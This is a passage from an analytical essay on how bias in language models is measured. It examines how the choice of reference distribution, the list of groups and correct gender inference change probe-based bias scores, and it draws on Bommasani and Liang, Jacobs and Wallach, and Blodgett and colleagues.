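Even a perfect measurement of associations would leave open which associations count as bias. In the running example, the probe's shares for "nurse" are 0.615 for women and 0.385 for men. The score depends on the reference distribution:

| Reference | Women's share in the reference | L1 distance | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.231 | Towards women |
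| A workforce that is 90% women | 0.9 | 0.569 | Towards men |
| A corpus in which 60% of gendered contexts are about women | 0.6 | 0.031 | Towards women |

Changing the reference can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model with a women's share of 0.75 would be more biased than the first relative to an equal split (0.5 against 0.231), but less biased relative to the workforce (0.3 against 0.569). Adjusting the first model until its shares were equal would remove all of its bias relative to an equal split, but increase its bias relative to the workforce from 0.569 to 0.8.

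The distances in the table aren't on the same scale either. If the women's share in the reference is r, the largest possible distance is twice the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 1 for the equal split, 1.8 for the workforce and 1.2 for the corpus. Dividing each distance by its maximum gives 0.231, 0.316 and 0.026, so the workforce still gives the highest score, but by a much smaller margin.

None of the eight criteria can settle which reference is right, because whether a language model should reflect the workforce or treat women and men equally depends on what the model is for. A correlation with labour statistics can show only that a measure captures something real about society. Someone using a model to estimate how many nurses are women would want it to reflect the workforce, but someone using it to assess individual applicants would not want the makeup of the workforce to affect the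 assessment.

### Should the reference be left open?

Bommasani and Liang let the user choose the reference for measuring bias. In their example, a translation model that exactly reproduces the properties of its training data has no bias relative to those data, but may be biased relative to a standard for society. Users must state their choice, which a fixed reference would hide, and people with different values can use the same method. Users can also make comparisons such as the one between GPT-2 and its training text.

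Jacobs and Wallach's work supports this to some extent. They describe constructs such as fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in conflicting ways. In some social science traditions, researchers won't measure such a construct until everyone agrees on one understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach find it more practical to require researchers to state which understanding they are measuring.

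But the choice of reference still has to be justified. A company could choose the reference that makes its model look best, and the mathematics would still be correct. A model that perfectly reproduced the associations of a misogynistic forum would score 0 if the forum were the reference. Calling that model unbiased would be misleading, even though training had not changed the associations.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that a dispute about values was framed as mathematics in the debate over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly classified Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A tool can't satisfy both definitions when reoffending rates differ between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach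 say the mathematical framing made the dispute less accessible to the people affected. A reference distribution in a formula could conceal a dispute about values in the same way.

Users may also choose an equal split only because they lack data. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, compares each group's share of the HolisticBias dataset with its share of the population. Where reliable statistics are missing, as for age, ability and body type, it uses an equal split instead. If one person in ten had a certain disability, a dataset that matched the population exactly would still be at an L1 distance of 0.8 from an equal split.

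On balance, leaving the reference open is better than fixing it, provided that researchers publish the shares as well as the score. Readers who prefer another reference can then recalculate the score. "Change" and "amplification" are the best terms for differences from a training text, and "bias" is best kept for differences from a standard that someone is prepared to defend.

### Harmful to whom?

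*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers about bias in language technology and raised a more basic objection, that many didn't explain what was harmful, to whom or why. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often focusing on system performance instead.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly. Representational harm occurs when it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to mention hiring software as a concern without testing any such software.

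Bommasani and Liang respond to part of this critique. They define bias explicitly and name several harms in their introduction, including unfair hiring, violent stereotypes about Muslims, and the psychological effects of stereotypes on the people they describe. However, they define bias only as divergence from a reference, so a score of 0.231 for "nurse" doesn't identify a harm. Representations with that score could lead a hiring system to reject male nurses, lead a chatbot to assume every nurse is a woman, or have no effect.

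Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harms matter in their own right, even if they never affect a hiring decision. Even so, the probe's score is evidence of such harm only if it predicts behaviour, because a representational harm requires the system to represent a group to someone, through a story, a translation or a search result. Users don't see the vector for "nurse", so a stereotype in it is a possible cause of harm rather than a harm in itself, and researchers still have to show how it would reach people.

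A more useful study would start with a specific harm. To study whether a hospital's software rejects men who apply for nursing jobs because of their gender, researchers could compare rejection rates for matched applications from women and men, then test whether changing the model's gender associations changes the gap. The rejection rates would be the evidence of harm, and the probe could help explain the gap. Blodgett and colleagues would also want the researchers to learn from the experience of the people affected, who may object to something that neither the probe nor the rejection rates measure.

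### When the model is right about gender

In "The nurse finished her shift", a model that represents the nurse as a woman is correct. It needs this information to choose the right pronoun later or to translate "nurse" into French. Yet the probe counts the sentence as an association with women, just as it would count a stereotype.

Suppose a corpus contains 600 contexts about female nurses and 400 about male nurses, all with clear pronouns. A probe that classified every vector correctly would give a score of 0.2 relative to an equal split. To give a score of 0, it would have to misclassify 100 more women as men than men as women. A developer who tried to lower the score could therefore make the model worse at representing people's gender, harming those people.

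Using the corpus as the reference removes this problem, but then the score reflects only the probe's mistakes, as in the carpenter example. Most people would call it biased to tend to treat a nurse as a woman when the text gives no reason to, or to ignore evidence that the nurse is a man. Neither reference isolates this tendency. Tests on unmarked sentences and matched pairs come much closer to measuring it than the overall count does.

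### Fixed groups

A probe also needs a fixed list of groups, although people disagree about what the groups are. Jacobs and Wallach point out that understandings of race and gender vary between cultures and over time. They prefer that people report their own identity, and warn that inferring it from other information is likely to cause harm even when done carefully. Bommasani and Liang acknowledge the disagreement about categories, but their experiments use two genders and three racial or ethnic groups.

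The list of labels can exclude people from the results. If a passage describes a non-binary nurse and the only labels are "women", "men" and "none", a careful annotator has to choose "none", and the score then leaves the passage out. Blodgett and colleagues say that failing to recognise that a group exists is a representational harm, so a measure of bias could itself contribute to that harm.

DivDist allows more groups, but adding one changes the meaning of an equal split. Suppose 30 of the 350 "none" contexts for "nurse" are about non-binary people and the probe now has a label for them:

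| Group | Contexts | Share | Share minus 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 0.588 | +0.255 |
| Men | 250 | 0.368 | +0.034 |
| Non-binary people | 30 | 0.044 | −0.289 |

The L1 distance rises from 0.231 to 0.578, although the model and text have not changed. The lean for men also changes from negative to positive. An equal split now implies that a third of the gendered contexts should be about non-binary people, which few people would propose as a standard. Researchers who add a group therefore need to reconsider the reference too, perhaps by using population shares or reporting each group's share instead of a combined score.

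### Limits that Bommasani and Liang acknowledge

The limitations section in the published version of *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* is more cautious than the title. Bommasani and Liang write that they don't fully understand how reliable their measures are for rare words or after broader changes to the method. They are also unsure how well the measures work for other social groups, languages other than English, and texts unlike Wikipedia. They recommend caution in using the measures to understand systems with serious consequences until researchers have tested the measures more thoroughly.

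They also chose not to provide a procedure for training a model to reduce its score, because they doubt that such training would make the technology less harmful. Their debiasing experiment supports that doubt, since methods that improved one metric usually made another worse. They warn that companies could use such scores for "ethics washing", presenting a good score instead of making real improvements.

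Bommasani and Liang also concede that the connection between bias, as language researchers understand it, and the harms of language technology is still "tenuous". They recommend user studies that document how a specific technology harms people in a specific setting, and they expect the conclusions to differ from those drawn from measures like theirs.
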